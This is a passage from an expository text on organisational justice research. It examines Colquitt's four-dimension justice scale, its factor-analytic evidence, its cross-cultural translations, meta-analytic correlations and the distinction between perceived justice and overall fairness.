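| Interpersonal | 4 | Respect, propriety | "Has (he/she) treated you with dignity?" |
| Informational | 5 | Truthfulness, justification | "Has (he/she) explained the procedures thoroughly?" |

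The first two procedural items come from Thibaut and Walker, and the other five from Leventhal. The interpersonal and informational items come from Bies and Moag, with some added from later research on what makes an explanation convincing, such as timeliness. Respondents answer on a scale from 1, "to a small extent", to 5, "to a large extent". Colquitt asks whether a decision followed the rules and does not use the word "fair" in any item, assuming that people who think the rules were followed will also think the decision fair.

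The brackets mark slots for the researcher to fill in. A study of university marking replaces "(outcome)" with "grade" and names the instructor as the person who carried out the procedure. A study of promotions would use "promotion" and the head of the panel. This lets researchers ask the same question in very different settings, which was difficult with the older scales, but the results depend on how they fill the slots. If "(outcome)" becomes "the rewards you get from your job", one employee may think of salary and another of an office with a window. The second slot needs a person, and someone rejected in an unsigned letter may not have anyone in mind.

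The slots also leave open the previous section's question of whether content or source defines a type of justice. Colquitt's procedural items refer to "those procedures" and don't mention a person, while the interpersonal and informational items refer to a named person. If procedural and interpersonal scores differ, the reason may be content (rules versus manners) or source (a system versus a person). But interpersonal and informational items are about the same person, so if they form separate factors, the content of the questions must be responsible.

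### What the items leave out

Leventhal's representation rule has no separate item. The voice item covers only part of the rule, whether respondents could express their own views and feelings. In the earlier example of a hospital that redesigns its night shifts, a night nurse whose manager happened to ask her opinion could give the highest score for voice, even if the manager had asked no other night staff.

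The scale also leaves out equality and need. All four distributive items compare the outcome with the respondent's work or performance, so someone can give an outcome a low distributive score and still think it fair, as in the earlier example of a bonus divided by need. The scale is best suited to outcomes people expect to earn, such as grades and performance pay, and it can mislead when an organisation distributes things by another principle.

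Colquitt's items also include no comparison person, although Adams made one central to equity theory. Ana felt underpaid when Ben's hourly rate rose and hers did not. The items would cover only her own pay and work, neither of which had changed. She might well think of Ben when judging whether her pay was "appropriate", but the researcher would not know whether she had.

### How researchers judge the fit of a model

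Colquitt then had to show that respondents' answers fell into four groups. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher fixes the groups, and a computer then finds the loadings and factor correlations that come closest to reproducing the data. Some gap always remains between the correlations the model implies and those in the data, and three statistics describe its size.

**Chi-square** (χ²) summarises the overall gap between the model and the data, and a larger value means a worse fit. Researchers compare it with the model's degrees of freedom, which is the number of separate facts in the data minus the number of quantities the computer estimates. If the model is exactly right, χ² should be close to the degrees of freedom. Any error in the model raises χ² more as the sample grows, so even a trivial error can produce a statistically significant result in a large survey.

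**The comparative fit index** (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which no items are related at all:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

where df stands for degrees of freedom and the zeros mark the baseline. A CFI of 0.90 means that the model has removed 90% of the baseline's misfit. Researchers in the 1990s often accepted 0.90 as good enough, and many now prefer 0.95.

**The root mean square error of approximation** (RMSEA) spreads the misfit over the degrees of freedom and allows for the size of the sample, N:

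RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

Lower is better here. By a common rule of thumb, values up to about 0.06 are good and values above 0.10 are poor.

Moorman's survey of 225 employees is an example. The model of all the variables had a χ² of 320.55 with 216 degrees of freedom, and the baseline model had 4,575.48 with 276. Subtracting the degrees of freedom from χ² leaves 104.55 for the model and 4,299.48 for the baseline. The first divided by the second is 0.024, so the CFI is 1 − 0.024, or about 0.98 (Moorman reports 0.97). The RMSEA is the square root of 104.55 / (216 × 224), or about 0.046. Both values indicate good fit, even though the χ² is statistically significant, which strictly means rejecting the model.

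A good fit does not show that a scale's items belong together. Moorman's model, for example, fitted well with the question about bias on the interactional scale. Researchers can also improve the fit by loosening the model after they have seen the data. Rasul and Masood's basic model had a χ² of 1,010 with 167 degrees of freedom and an RMSEA of 0.096. When they let the errors of a few pairs of items correlate, the χ² fell to 522 with 163 degrees of freedom and the RMSEA fell to 0.064.

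They concluded that a single overall justice factor lay behind the three dimensions. But with only three dimensions, a model with an overall factor always fits exactly as well as one with three correlated factors, because its three loadings can reproduce the three correlations. The improvement in fit must have come from the correlated errors, so it isn't evidence for the overall factor.

### Two samples and four models

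Colquitt tested the scale on two groups. In Study 1, 301 university students judged their grades and their instructor. In Study 2, 337 employees of a company that made car parts judged decisions at work. Colquitt compared four ways of grouping the 20 items:

| Model | Grouping of the justice items | CFI, students | CFI, employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | All 20 items together | 0.65 | 0.61 |
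| Two factors | Distributive; everything else | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Three factors | Distributive; procedural; interactional | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Four factors | Distributive; procedural; interpersonal; informational | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The simplest alternative is a one-factor model, which assumes that people answer every question from a general feeling about how fairly they have been treated. It fits badly in both groups. Separating outcomes from everything else improves the fit most, which is consistent with the long history of that distinction.

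Comparing the three-factor and four-factor models tests Greenberg's proposal to divide interactional justice into interpersonal and informational justice. Among the students, the fourth factor raises the CFI by only 0.04, so a researcher who preferred simple models might have kept three. Among the employees, it raises the CFI by 0.13, and the remaining share of the baseline misfit falls from 19% to 6%. Because the interpersonal and informational items are about the same person, this improvement is the best evidence in the two studies that people judge an authority's manners separately from the quality of the explanations.

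These values describe models that contain both the 20 justice items and 11 items measuring the attitudes and behaviour that Colquitt's scale was meant to predict. The degrees of freedom make sense only if all 31 items are included. Twenty items give 20 × 21 / 2 = 210 variances and covariances, and a four-factor model of them would have 164 degrees of freedom. Thirty-one items give 31 × 32 / 2 = 496. A model with four justice factors and four outcome factors has 31 loadings, 31 error variances and 28 correlations between factors to estimate, 90 quantities in all, which leaves 406 degrees of freedom. By the same count, the models with three, two and one justice factors have 413, 419 and 424.

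All four models group the outcome items in the same way, so these items cannot explain why one model fits better than another. They do affect the absolute fit values, however. The fit for the 20 items that a later researcher would use could be somewhat better or worse than the CFI of 0.92 for all 31.

The four models also leave out some plausible groupings. The three-factor model merges interpersonal with informational justice, but no model merges informational with procedural justice and keeps interpersonal justice separate. That grouping is a plausible alternative because Greenberg's account treats explanations as the social side of procedures.

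### How distinct is distinct enough?

The students' procedural and informational scores correlated at 0.46, which sounds comfortably low. But random error in the answers weakens the correlation between any two scores. If a student misreads one question and is distracted during another, the two scores will track each other less closely than the student's actual opinions do. Researchers can estimate the correlation without this error by dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which were 0.78 for the procedural scale and 0.79 for the informational one:

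0.46 / √(0.78 × 0.79) = 0.46 / 0.785 ≈ 0.59

The factor model, which separates what the items share from what is unique to each, gave 0.60. The two methods' results agree because both make much the same correction.

The seven-item procedural scale's alpha of 0.78 implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.34. This is unsurprising, since a course can have consistent marking but no appeals. The procedural score therefore summarises several loosely related opinions, and two students with the same score may have quite different complaints.

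Among the car-parts employees, procedural and informational justice correlated at 0.74, above the limit of 0.7 that Lambert and Newman suggest for two distinct constructs. The two share about 55% of their variance, compared with about 36% among the students, where the correlation was 0.60. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 77 of every 100 employees in the top half for procedural justice would also be in the top half for informational justice. With no correlation it would be 50, and with the students' correlation about 70.

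There are several possible reasons for such a close relationship, and they have different implications:

- An explanation may be most of what an employee knows about a procedure. Greenberg expected informational justice to work in this way, and on this view the two constructs are separate but one strongly influences the other.
- Some of the informational items mention the procedures explicitly, so the wording may push the scores together.
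- Employees who like their manager may give high marks to everything. This would raise all the correlations, although the poor fit of the one-factor model shows that it cannot be the whole story.

The distinction can still be useful when the two scores correlate at 0.74, but studying it takes a larger sample. A researcher who enters both scores in one analysis, to see which of them predicts trust, has to rely on the employees who rated the two differently. The researcher needs about 2.2 times as many respondents to estimate each effect as precisely as with two unrelated predictors. A sample of 337 employees therefore gives about the same precision as 150 would if the scores were unrelated.

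The evidence for four dimensions, rather than three or five, also depends on how low a correlation must be for two measures to count as separate dimensions. Colquitt and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found that interpersonal and informational justice correlated at 0.57, or 0.66 after correction for measurement error, which they considered low enough to treat the two as separate. In the same review, measures of process control, or voice, and measures of Leventhal's rules correlated at 0.50, or 0.67 after correction. By that standard, there is about as much reason to treat voice as a separate dimension as there is for informational justice. Colquitt's scale groups voice with Leventhal's rules because the theory treats both as parts of procedural justice, and none of his four models tested whether respondents would have separated them.

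### What the scores predicted

If the four dimensions are distinct, they should be related to different things. Colquitt used structural equation modelling, which combines a factor analysis with a set of predictive paths between the factors. Each path shows how strongly one dimension is related to an outcome when the model takes account of the others. Colquitt chose in advance an outcome that each dimension should predict:

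| Dimension | Students | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Satisfaction with the grade | Belief that good work brings rewards |
| Procedural | Following the rules of the course | Commitment to the group |
| Interpersonal | Evaluation of the instructor | Helping behaviour |
| Informational | Collective esteem | Collective esteem |

Collective esteem is how much people value belonging to a group, in these studies the class or the workplace. Lind and Tyler's relational model gives a reason to expect a link between explanations and collective esteem, since an authority who takes the trouble to explain things shows people that they matter.

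The results broadly supported the pairings, and they would be hard to explain if the scale measured just one thing.

In Study 1, however, Colquitt also added a path to the model after seeing the data. Researchers often do this because the software lists the changes that would most improve the fit. Some of those changes will reflect chance features of the sample. An added path is a reasonable hypothesis for the next study, but it does not count as a successful prediction in the study it came from.

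Colquitt also noted that each study relied only on respondents' own reports, which is a more general limit. As in the survey about pay rises, a good or bad mood could have affected all of a person's answers. People are also likely to overstate their own helpful behaviour. Mood would not easily produce the particular pattern of pairings in the table, so the reliance on self-reports casts more doubt on how strong the relationships are than on whether the dimensions are distinct.

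Some earlier researchers guarded against this better, even though their scales were less tidy. Folger and Konovsky measured each employee's general tendency to react negatively, allowed for it in their analysis, and took the size of pay rises from company records. Moorman asked supervisors to rate their employees' citizenship behaviour, so the fairness scores and the behaviour ratings came from different people. But this method has a drawback, because a supervisor who likes an employee may both treat her well and rate her generously.

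*Dominance analysis of two measures of organizational justice* later used answers from 214 working students to compare how well Moorman's three scales and Colquitt's four predicted the outcomes Colquitt had chosen. Moorman's scales appeared to predict some of these outcomes better, which complicates the case for replacing the old scales.

This may be because Moorman's items are mixed. An employee who says that her supervisor considered her viewpoint is reporting both that she had a say and that she was treated with respect, and an item that captures both can predict more than an item that captures one. A company that only wants to know which teams are likely to lose staff could reasonably prefer the mixed items. They are less useful to a company that wants to know what to change, because a low score could mean that supervisors are ignoring people's evidence or being rude.

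## Has the four-part structure held up in later studies?

Colquitt's evidence for four dimensions came from one group of American students and one of American car-parts workers. Researchers have since given the same 20 items to employees in Europe, Asia, Latin America and Australia, and most of them have found four factors. They disagree more about whether the procedural items belong together, and about how much each of the four scores adds to the other three.

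### Translations

*Psychometric properties of Colquitt's Organizational Justice Scale in Argentine workers* (Omar, Salessi and colleagues, 2018) lists six earlier translations that reproduced the four factors. Their samples included 405 Italian hospital employees, 312 Norwegian army officers, 229 Japanese employees and 383 Puerto Rican workers. The paper's own sample of 406 Argentine workers also supported four factors.

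*Test of the Construct and Criteria Validity of a German Measure* reports a different kind of support for the German version, from two studies. Among 227 employees, each dimension had its own pattern of correlations with supervisors' behaviour. Among another 315, the scale predicted intentions to leave, job satisfaction, stress and helpfulness towards colleagues, as theory suggested.

Two translations allow a direct comparison with Colquitt's four models. Díaz-Gracia, Barbaranelli and Moreno-Jiménez (2014) surveyed 460 service employees for *Spanish version of Colquitt’s Organizational Justice Scale*. Hashemi Sheykhshabani and Rajabi (2011) surveyed 355 employees of a water and power organisation in Iran for *An Investigation of Validity and Reliability of Four-factor Organizational Justice Scale*.

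| Model | Spain: CFI | Spain: RMSEA | Iran: CFI | Iran: RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Two factors | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Three factors | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Four factors | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The Spanish figures are close to those for Colquitt's car-parts workers. Procedural and distributive justice correlated at 0.71 in Spain, so Díaz-Gracia and colleagues also tested a model that merged the two, and the CFI fell to 0.87. They add that the 99% confidence interval for the correlation, 0.63 to 0.79, excludes 1. The drop in fit is better evidence that the two are distinct, because in a large sample even a correlation of 0.95 would pass the confidence-interval test.

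The Iranian result is weaker than it looks. Hashemi Sheykhshabani and Rajabi explored the data, dropped an item that belonged to no factor, and then ran the confirmatory analysis on the same 355 people. They also made two adjustments to the four-factor model but none to its rivals. Some of the rise from 0.84 to 0.97 must come from these choices.

Vaamonde, Omar and Salessi (2018), in *From Organizational Justice Perceptions to Turnover Intentions*, report a CFI of 0.94 and an RMSEA of 0.03 for the Argentine version. However, they also report a χ² of 2.36 times the degrees of freedom, which in a sample of 406 implies an RMSEA of about 0.06. That is the same as in Spain and still good.

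### Does voice belong with the other procedural items?

The Spanish and Argentine researchers compared only models that keep Colquitt's seven procedural items together, so their tests could not show whether those items should be split. In the Iranian researchers' exploratory analysis, which could have split them, six of the items formed one factor and the other belonged to none. In *A step toward a common measure of organizational justice*, Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet (2010) also used exploratory factor analysis, on answers from Australian public-sector employees. They found support for the four dimensions and evidence of a further factor, which they called "procedural-voice". An earlier version of the paper, *A step toward a common measure of organizational fairness*, links this factor to the effect of voice on perceived fairness.

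The item loadings from Spain and Iran suggest a similar split. In Spain, the items on expressing views, influencing the result and appealing loaded on the procedural factor at only 0.53 to 0.61, while those on consistency, bias, accuracy and ethics loaded at 0.71 to 0.87. In Iran, the items on influencing the result and expressing views had the highest loadings, at 0.82 and 0.71, and the other retained items ranged from 0.43 to 0.54. One explanation is that the seven items form two loose clusters, one about what the employee could do and one about how the organisation ran the procedure. A single factor would then mostly reflect whichever cluster's items correlate more strongly in that workforce.

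The Iranian researchers dropped the item on freedom from bias. Folger and Konovsky had also dropped their bias items, because of low reliability. Employees may find bias hard to judge, since they rarely see how a manager treats everyone else.

An averaged procedural score can therefore be hard to interpret. A company that consults everybody but applies its rules erratically could get the same score as one that consults nobody but applies its rules strictly.

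### Studies that found fewer factors

Most of the studies that found fewer factors used older scales. Abril, Waldzus and Collins (2020), in *Validation of the Organizational Justice Scale in a Portuguese Context*, gave a translation of Niehoff and Moorman's items to 115 technical staff at a public organisation. The answers formed the expected three factors, but formal procedures and interactional justice correlated at 0.77, while distributive justice correlated at about 0.25 with either. They concluded that the first two could count as a single procedural factor, which leaves two dimensions. They also cite a Turkish study that found no support for a separate interpersonal factor.

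Park, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability and validity of the Korean version of organizational justice questionnaire*, tested 13 items derived from Moorman's scale, none of which measured distributive justice, on 303 workers. A two-factor model fitted well (CFI 0.965), but the first factor accounted for 63% of the variation in the answers and the second for only 6%. When Park and colleagues analysed the 131 women separately, they found one factor, and they then reported results for men and women together. An earlier Japanese study of the same questionnaire had found two factors among men and three among women.

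These differences may be accidents of small samples, because exploratory methods can gain or lose a minor factor when a few answers change. If they are real, the questionnaire lacks measurement invariance, which means that it does not work the same way in both groups and their scores cannot be safely compared. A gap between men's and women's procedural scores might then reflect differences in how they understood the questions. Likewise, finding four factors in both Spain and Iran does not show that a score of 3 means the same in both countries.

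None of this tells strongly against Colquitt's four dimensions, because Moorman's interactional items include some that Colquitt counts as procedural.

### The two large meta-analyses

Single studies vary, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses, which average the correlations from many samples and give larger samples more weight. The 2001 review by Colquitt and colleagues covered 183 studies published from 1975. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, in *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (2013), covered 493 independent samples. The 2013 correlations among the dimensions are below, with the values corrected for measurement error in brackets:

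| | Distributive | Interpersonal | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 0.51 (0.61) | 0.50 (0.59) | 0.51 (0.66) |
| Distributive | | 0.37 (0.43) | 0.39 (0.53) |
| Interpersonal | | | 0.64 (0.74) |

The averages are 0.49 before correction and 0.59 after it. By convention these are strong correlations, but they are well short of 1.

The correlations vary widely around the averages. The 2013 review estimates that the corrected correlation between procedural and informational justice ranges from 0.31 to 1.00 in the middle 80% of settings. In some workplaces people judge procedures and explanations fairly independently, while in others the two scores are practically interchangeable, so the right number of factors may differ from one workplace to another.

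Some of the variation in results comes from the questions used to measure justice. In the 2001 review, distributive justice correlated 0.27 with measures of process control, 0.46 with measures of Leventhal's rules, and 0.63 with scales that mixed procedural and interactional items. Colquitt and colleagues called for a moratorium on these mixed scales, which 35 of the studies they reviewed had used.

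Both reviews also related the dimensions to attitudes and behaviour. Each cell gives the uncorrected correlation from 2001 and then the one from 2013:

| | Procedural | Distributive | Interpersonal | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the organisation | 0.48 / 0.45 | 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.16 / 0.35 | 0.26 / 0.32 |
| Trust | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.48 / 0.40 | – / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.54 |
| Citizenship behaviour | 0.19 / 0.23 | 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.23 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.30 |
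| Performance | 0.30 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.03 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.13 |

The two sets of figures are only roughly comparable. The 2001 procedural column includes the mixed scales, the 2001 figures for citizenship behaviour cover only help given to individuals, and the 2013 figures for trust cover only trust in the supervisor.

Fairness is much more closely related to attitudes than to behaviour. In the 2013 review, the strongest correlation with performance was 0.19, which means that fairness scores account for less than 4% of the variation in performance. The largest change between the reviews was in the correlation between commitment and interpersonal justice, which rose from 0.16 to 0.35. The earlier figure came from two samples and the later one from 23.

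The 2013 review also tested the popular idea that people repay fair treatment to whoever provided it. It compared justice from the supervisor with justice from the organisation across 36 pairings of a type of justice with an attitude or behaviour. Only three showed a significant match between the source of the justice and the target of the response. One of them was procedural justice and trust in the supervisor, which correlated at 0.61 when the justice questions were about the supervisor and at 0.41 when they were about the organisation.

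### Shared and unique contributions

The four scores overlap, so their correlations with commitment partly count the same thing. Multiple regression separates this overlap from what each score adds. For example, the corrected correlations in the 2013 review are 0.53 between procedural justice and commitment, 0.38 between informational justice and commitment, and 0.66 between the two justice dimensions.

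The share of variation that a single score explains is its correlation squared. Procedural justice alone therefore explains 28% of the variation in commitment, and informational justice alone explains 14%. With both in the equation, the standardised coefficient for informational justice is

(0.38 − 0.66 × 0.53) / (1 − 0.66²) ≈ 0.05

and the coefficient for procedural justice, calculated the same way, is 0.49. Together they explain about 28%, hardly more than procedural justice alone. Almost everything that informational justice can predict about commitment, procedural justice predicts as well.

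The formula also explains how a coefficient can be negative when the correlation is positive. If informational justice had correlated with commitment at between 0 and 0.35 (0.66 × 0.53), its coefficient would have been negative even though employees who received better explanations were more committed. This happened to interpersonal justice in the 2001 regressions, where it correlated positively with commitment but had a coefficient of −0.18. That coefficient does not show that politeness makes people less committed.

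The four dimensions overlap heavily in the 2001 regressions that include all of them. Together they explained 57% of the variation in how employees rated the authority they dealt with, such as their supervisor. Distributive justice uniquely explained 6%, informational justice 5%, interpersonal justice 4% and procedural justice none. The remaining 42%, nearly three quarters of the explained variation, cannot be attributed to any single dimension.

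The dimension that appears redundant varies with the outcome and the sample. Procedural justice made the largest unique contribution to commitment in the 2001 review, at 9%. In the Spanish study, it correlated with all six measures of job satisfaction and workplace rudeness but had no significant unique effect on any of them. Distributive justice was mainly related to satisfaction with pay and promotion, while interpersonal and informational justice were related to satisfaction with supervision and to rudeness.

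A dimension can also have a larger effect than its unique contribution suggests. If explanations work mainly by changing how people see the procedure, as Greenberg expected, a regression that includes both informational and procedural justice scores will attribute to procedural justice an effect that began with a good explanation. This may partly explain why, in the 2013 review, informational justice had the smallest unique effect on the quality of employees' relationship with their employer (0.11, against 0.36 for interpersonal and 0.35 for procedural justice).

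### What same-source surveys do to the correlations

In most of these studies, employees rated fairness and reported their attitudes in the same questionnaire, so a good mood could have raised both. Colquitt and colleagues warned in 2001 that this could inflate many of the relationships between the two.

Suppose mood makes up 15% of the variation in each score, and the opinions underneath correlate at 0.40. The scores will then correlate at

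0.15 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.49

which happens to be the average in the 2013 review. The usual correction for measurement error makes this worse. It removes random mistakes, which lower correlations, but it treats shared mood as real agreement and scales it up along with everything else.

Same-source answers probably explain part of the gap between attitudes and performance in the table, since supervisors often supply the performance ratings. They are a poor explanation for the differences among the dimensions, because mood should raise all six correlations by similar amounts, and these range from 0.37 to 0.64.

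### One score from all 20 items

Many applied researchers ignore the dimensions and average all the answers. In *The impact of perceived organizational justice on job satisfaction among police officers*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,271 officers in one Chinese city using Colquitt's scale. They used the total score and reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.977. The total score correlated with job satisfaction at 0.705.

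An alpha of 0.977 for 20 items implies an average correlation between items of 0.68. The total is therefore a precise measure of whatever the items share, but, as Cortina warned, a high alpha is not evidence of a single dimension. Two very different sets of answers would give the same alpha:

- Every pair of items correlates at 0.68, so that there is one factor.
- Items within the same dimension correlate at 0.90 and items from different dimensions at 0.62, so that there are four factors, which correlate at about 0.69.

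In the Iranian data, alpha for the whole scale was 0.91, yet a one-factor model fit poorly (CFI 0.59). The officers' average correlation of 0.68 is still high, roughly twice the Iranian figure. It suggests that either their opinions of the four dimensions were unusually close or many of them ticked the same column all the way down the page.

Averaging all 20 items into one score also gives more weight to the dimensions for which Colquitt wrote more items. A one-point improvement in procedural justice, which has seven items, raises the score by 0.35, while the same improvement in distributive justice, which has four, raises it by 0.20.

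Zhang and colleagues checked for same-source bias with Harman's test, which pools the items from all the questionnaires and measures how much of their variation the first component accounts for. They found 18.4%, below the usual limit of 40%, but this is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If the 20 justice items correlate at 0.68 on average, they alone would make the first component account for at least 22% of the variation across all 63 items. Including the reported reliabilities and correlations of the other three scales raises the minimum to about 40%. The test is lenient in any case, because a mood that accounted for a fifth of the variation in every answer would pass it.

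Measuring the dimensions separately can reveal differences that a total score conceals. Vaamonde and colleagues measured all four among 408 Argentine employees and asked about burnout, job satisfaction and plans to leave. Distributive, procedural and interpersonal justice were related to plans to leave through both burnout and satisfaction, but informational justice only through satisfaction. A company trying to reduce burnout could not learn this from a single score. However, these results also come from one survey and do not establish causation.

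### Four dimensions, three, two or one?

The four-part structure is best supported when researchers use Colquitt's items and want to describe how people's answers group together. In Spain, dividing interactional justice into two parts raised the CFI from 0.81 to 0.94.

A three-part structure, which treats interactional justice as one dimension, suits the scales of Moorman and of Niehoff and Moorman, because they do not have separate interpersonal and informational items. The high correlation between those two dimensions in the 2013 review, 0.74 after correction, also gives some support to merging them. But employees usually rate the same supervisor on both, which would raise the correlation even if they judged manners and explanations separately.

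The main support for two dimensions, distributive justice and everything else, comes from samples like the Portuguese one, where procedures and treatment were nearly inseparable. A two-dimension structure also fits the view, which Bies held for a time, that treatment is the interpersonal part of procedure.

The remaining possibility is a general sense of fairness that influences every answer, with specific dimensions beneath it. McGonigle's early dissertation supported this, since Greenberg's four dimensions fitted the data only with a general factor added. The 2013 correlations allow a further check. If a general factor alone connected the four dimensions, then multiplying the correlations of two separate pairs should give the same result however the dimensions are paired. The three results are:

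- procedural–distributive × interpersonal–informational: 0.61 × 0.74 = 0.45
- procedural–interpersonal × distributive–informational: 0.59 × 0.53 = 0.31
- procedural–informational × distributive–interpersonal: 0.66 × 0.43 = 0.28

The last two are close to each other, as a general factor would imply, but the first is much larger. A general factor can account for most of the overlap, but at least one pair, probably interpersonal and informational justice, shares something beyond that factor.

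In the 2001 review, Colquitt and his colleagues objected to mixing dimensions in one score, but in 2012 he argued that the next advances were likely to come from aggregating justice concepts. The two positions are compatible if researchers measure the dimensions separately and then estimate what they share. With 4,271 respondents, Zhang and colleagues had enough data to estimate a general factor and four specific factors together, and to test whether any specific factor still predicted job satisfaction after accounting for the general one.

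## Is following fair rules the same as seeming fair?

Researchers can estimate how fair someone thinks a decision was from the 20 answers on Colquitt's scale, or they can ask directly. An indirect question, such as "Have those procedures been applied consistently?", is about whether the organisation followed a rule, and the researcher infers that a consistent procedure seems fair. A direct question, such as "How fair were those procedures?", lets respondents decide for themselves what fairness requires.

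A person's view of whether a process followed fair rules can differ from their view of whether it was fair. The accountant who missed her promotion might agree that the panel held everyone to the same criteria and used accurate information, but still think the process was unfair because the criteria favoured people who could work late. She might also know that the panel broke its own rules by letting one candidate reschedule, but think this was fair because his child was ill.

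### Justice and fairness as separate constructs

Most researchers used to ask people directly about fairness, and 74 of 114 self-report studies had used direct measures. Indirect questions, which ask whether rules were followed, have two advantages that Colquitt's work relies on. First, answers about rules show an organisation what to change, whereas a low fairness rating shows only that something is wrong. Colquitt argues that separating the dimensions gives managers four distinct ways to make decisions seem fairer. Second, indirect questions let researchers study what explains the fairness judgement. To find out whether consistency makes a procedure seem fair, a researcher needs separate measures of consistency and fairness. The 2001 review by Colquitt and colleagues could show that the dimensions contributed separately to people's fairness judgements only because some studies had measured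 both.

Reviewers long treated this as a difference in the style of question, as Colquitt and Zipay (2015), in *Justice, Fairness, and Employee Reactions*, point out. Colquitt and Jessica Rodell argued in *Measuring Justice and Fairness* (2015) that the two kinds of question measure different things. They define justice as perceived adherence to rules of appropriate decision-making, such as equity, consistency and respect. Fairness is a global perception of appropriateness, which tends to follow from justice. They also distinguish measures that separate the dimensions from those that do not, which gives four kinds of measure:

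| | Separate dimensions | Everything together |
|---|---|---|
| Were the rules followed? (justice) | "Are those procedures free of bias?" | The average of all 20 rule items |
| Was it fair? (fairness) | "How fair were those procedures?" | "Does your supervisor act fairly?" |

Many researchers still use "justice" and "fairness" interchangeably, so a study's items show what it measured better than its title does. Even as Colquitt and Rodell define it, justice is a perception.

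Items that measure overall fairness must not lean towards one dimension. Colquitt recommends broad verbs such as "is" and "acts", because "treats" may make people think of manners. One published item, "My supervisor always gives me a fair deal", seems to lean towards outcomes. Rule items and overall items also differ in scope. A rule item may concern a single appraisal, while "My supervisor is a fair person" covers years of experience, so a gap between the two scores could come from the different periods people had in mind.

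### How much do the rules explain?

Colquitt, Long and colleagues (2015), in *Adding the "In" to Justice*, asked employees in the south-eastern United States how far their supervisor followed rules of fairness, and included three items on overall fairness. Overall fairness correlated at 0.65 with procedural justice, 0.60 with distributive, 0.69 with interpersonal and 0.72 with informational. These four scores overlap, so their contributions can't be added together. A regression based on the correlations implies that they jointly explain about 58% of the variation in overall fairness.

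Random error can't explain much of the remaining 42%, because every scale had an alpha of at least 0.94. The true share may be lower than 58%, since people answered all the questions in one sitting and a good mood would have raised every answer. In the same regression, interpersonal and informational justice have coefficients of about 0.29 each, procedural justice 0.20 and distributive justice 0.07. This may be because the fairness items were about the supervisor as a person, and people probably judge a person more by manners and honesty than by the size of a bonus.

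Some of the gap between following fair rules and seeming fair comes from averaging the rule items, which gives every rule the same weight. Fortin, Nadisic and Cuguero (2009) also point out that equity, equality and need conflict, because a manager dividing a bonus has to choose one or compromise between them. By contrast, a procedure can be consistent, accurate and open to appeal at the same time.

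Cropanzano, Fortin and Kirk (2015), in *How do we know when we are treated fairly?*, conclude that in some situations people do not consider the rules systematically. Colquitt adds that the overall judgement can also be affected by mood and by qualities of a supervisor that the rules do not cover, such as flexibility. Colquitt and Zipay describe experiments in which participants who first wrote about how it feels to be uncertain reacted more strongly than others to the same fair or unfair treatment.

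### Overall fairness as the link

If fairness follows from justice, it may explain why justice matters. For example, an employee sees that her manager applies the rules consistently, concludes that the manager is fair, and becomes more committed as a result. Overall fairness would then be a mediator, a step through which justice affects commitment. This can be tested with correlations. Suppose procedural justice correlates at 0.65 with overall fairness, and overall fairness correlates at 0.50 with commitment. If the whole effect passes through overall fairness, procedural justice and commitment should correlate at 0.65 × 0.50, or about 0.33. A much higher correlation would mean that the rules also affect commitment in some other way.

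*The Role Of Overall Justice Judgments In Organizational Justice Research* (Ambrose and Schminke, 2009) reports two studies. In the first, overall justice judgements mediated the relationship between the specific dimensions of justice and employees' attitudes. In the second, they did the same for employees' behaviour, which was rated by supervisors rather than by the employees themselves. Some of the overall items used the word "treats", so they may have measured manners more than the other dimensions. Kim and Leung (2007) found a similar pattern for job satisfaction and plans to leave, and *The mediating role of overall fairness perception* supports it with 150 employees of Malaysian financial institutions.

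These correlations do not show whether the rule ratings or the overall impression of fairness comes first. In fairness heuristic theory, the overall impression comes first, so an employee who has already decided that her manager is fair might rate the manager as consistent without having checked. Overall fairness would then cause both the rule ratings and the commitment, and the predicted correlation would still be 0.65 × 0.50. Researchers have treated overall fairness both as an effect of the specific dimensions and, as Rodell and Colquitt did in 2009, as a cause of them.

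An experiment can show whether following a particular rule makes a procedure seem fairer. If a researcher randomly gives some people a chance to speak and then asks everyone how fair the procedure was, any difference in their ratings must come from the chance to speak. It is much harder to test in this way whether attitudes towards an employer develop similarly, because they form over years.

### Broken rules

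The lowest answer on Colquitt's scale is that a rule was followed only to a very small extent. An employee whose manager hardly speaks to her and one whose manager insults her might both give that answer about politeness. Colquitt and colleagues call this continuum truncation, meaning the scale covers only part of the range of people's experiences.

They first interviewed 50 managers and professionals on a part-time business degree. Each took part in two interviews a month apart. One asked how they react when managers follow rules, for example by being respectful, and the other how they react when managers break them, for example by being rude. The researchers counted how often each kind of reaction came up:

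| Reaction | When managers follow rules | When managers break rules |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction from work | 6 | 155 |
| Hostility | 0 | 62 |
| Behaviour that harms the organisation | 2 | 46 |
| Trust (gained or lost) | 40 | 48 |
| Self-esteem (raised or lowered) | 45 | 14 |
| Treating the manager in kind | 23 | 8 |

Breaking fairness rules therefore did not always have a stronger effect than following them, although several scholars had assumed that people notice fairness only when it is missing. However, the counts measure how often people mentioned a reaction, not how strong it was.

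In the second study, researchers wrote a violation item as the opposite of each of the 20 rule items, making 40 in all. Employees answered the items and reported their attitudes a month later, and their supervisors rated their behaviour a month after that. Of the 507 people who signed up, 143 had complete data from both employee and supervisor. Adding the violation items raised the share of variation explained from 29% to 35% for hostility, from 35% to 39% for distraction and from 15% to 20% for counterproductive behaviour. For helpfulness it rose only from 17% to 18%, and for task performance it stayed at 20%. The longer scale did better for 7 of the 12 outcomes.

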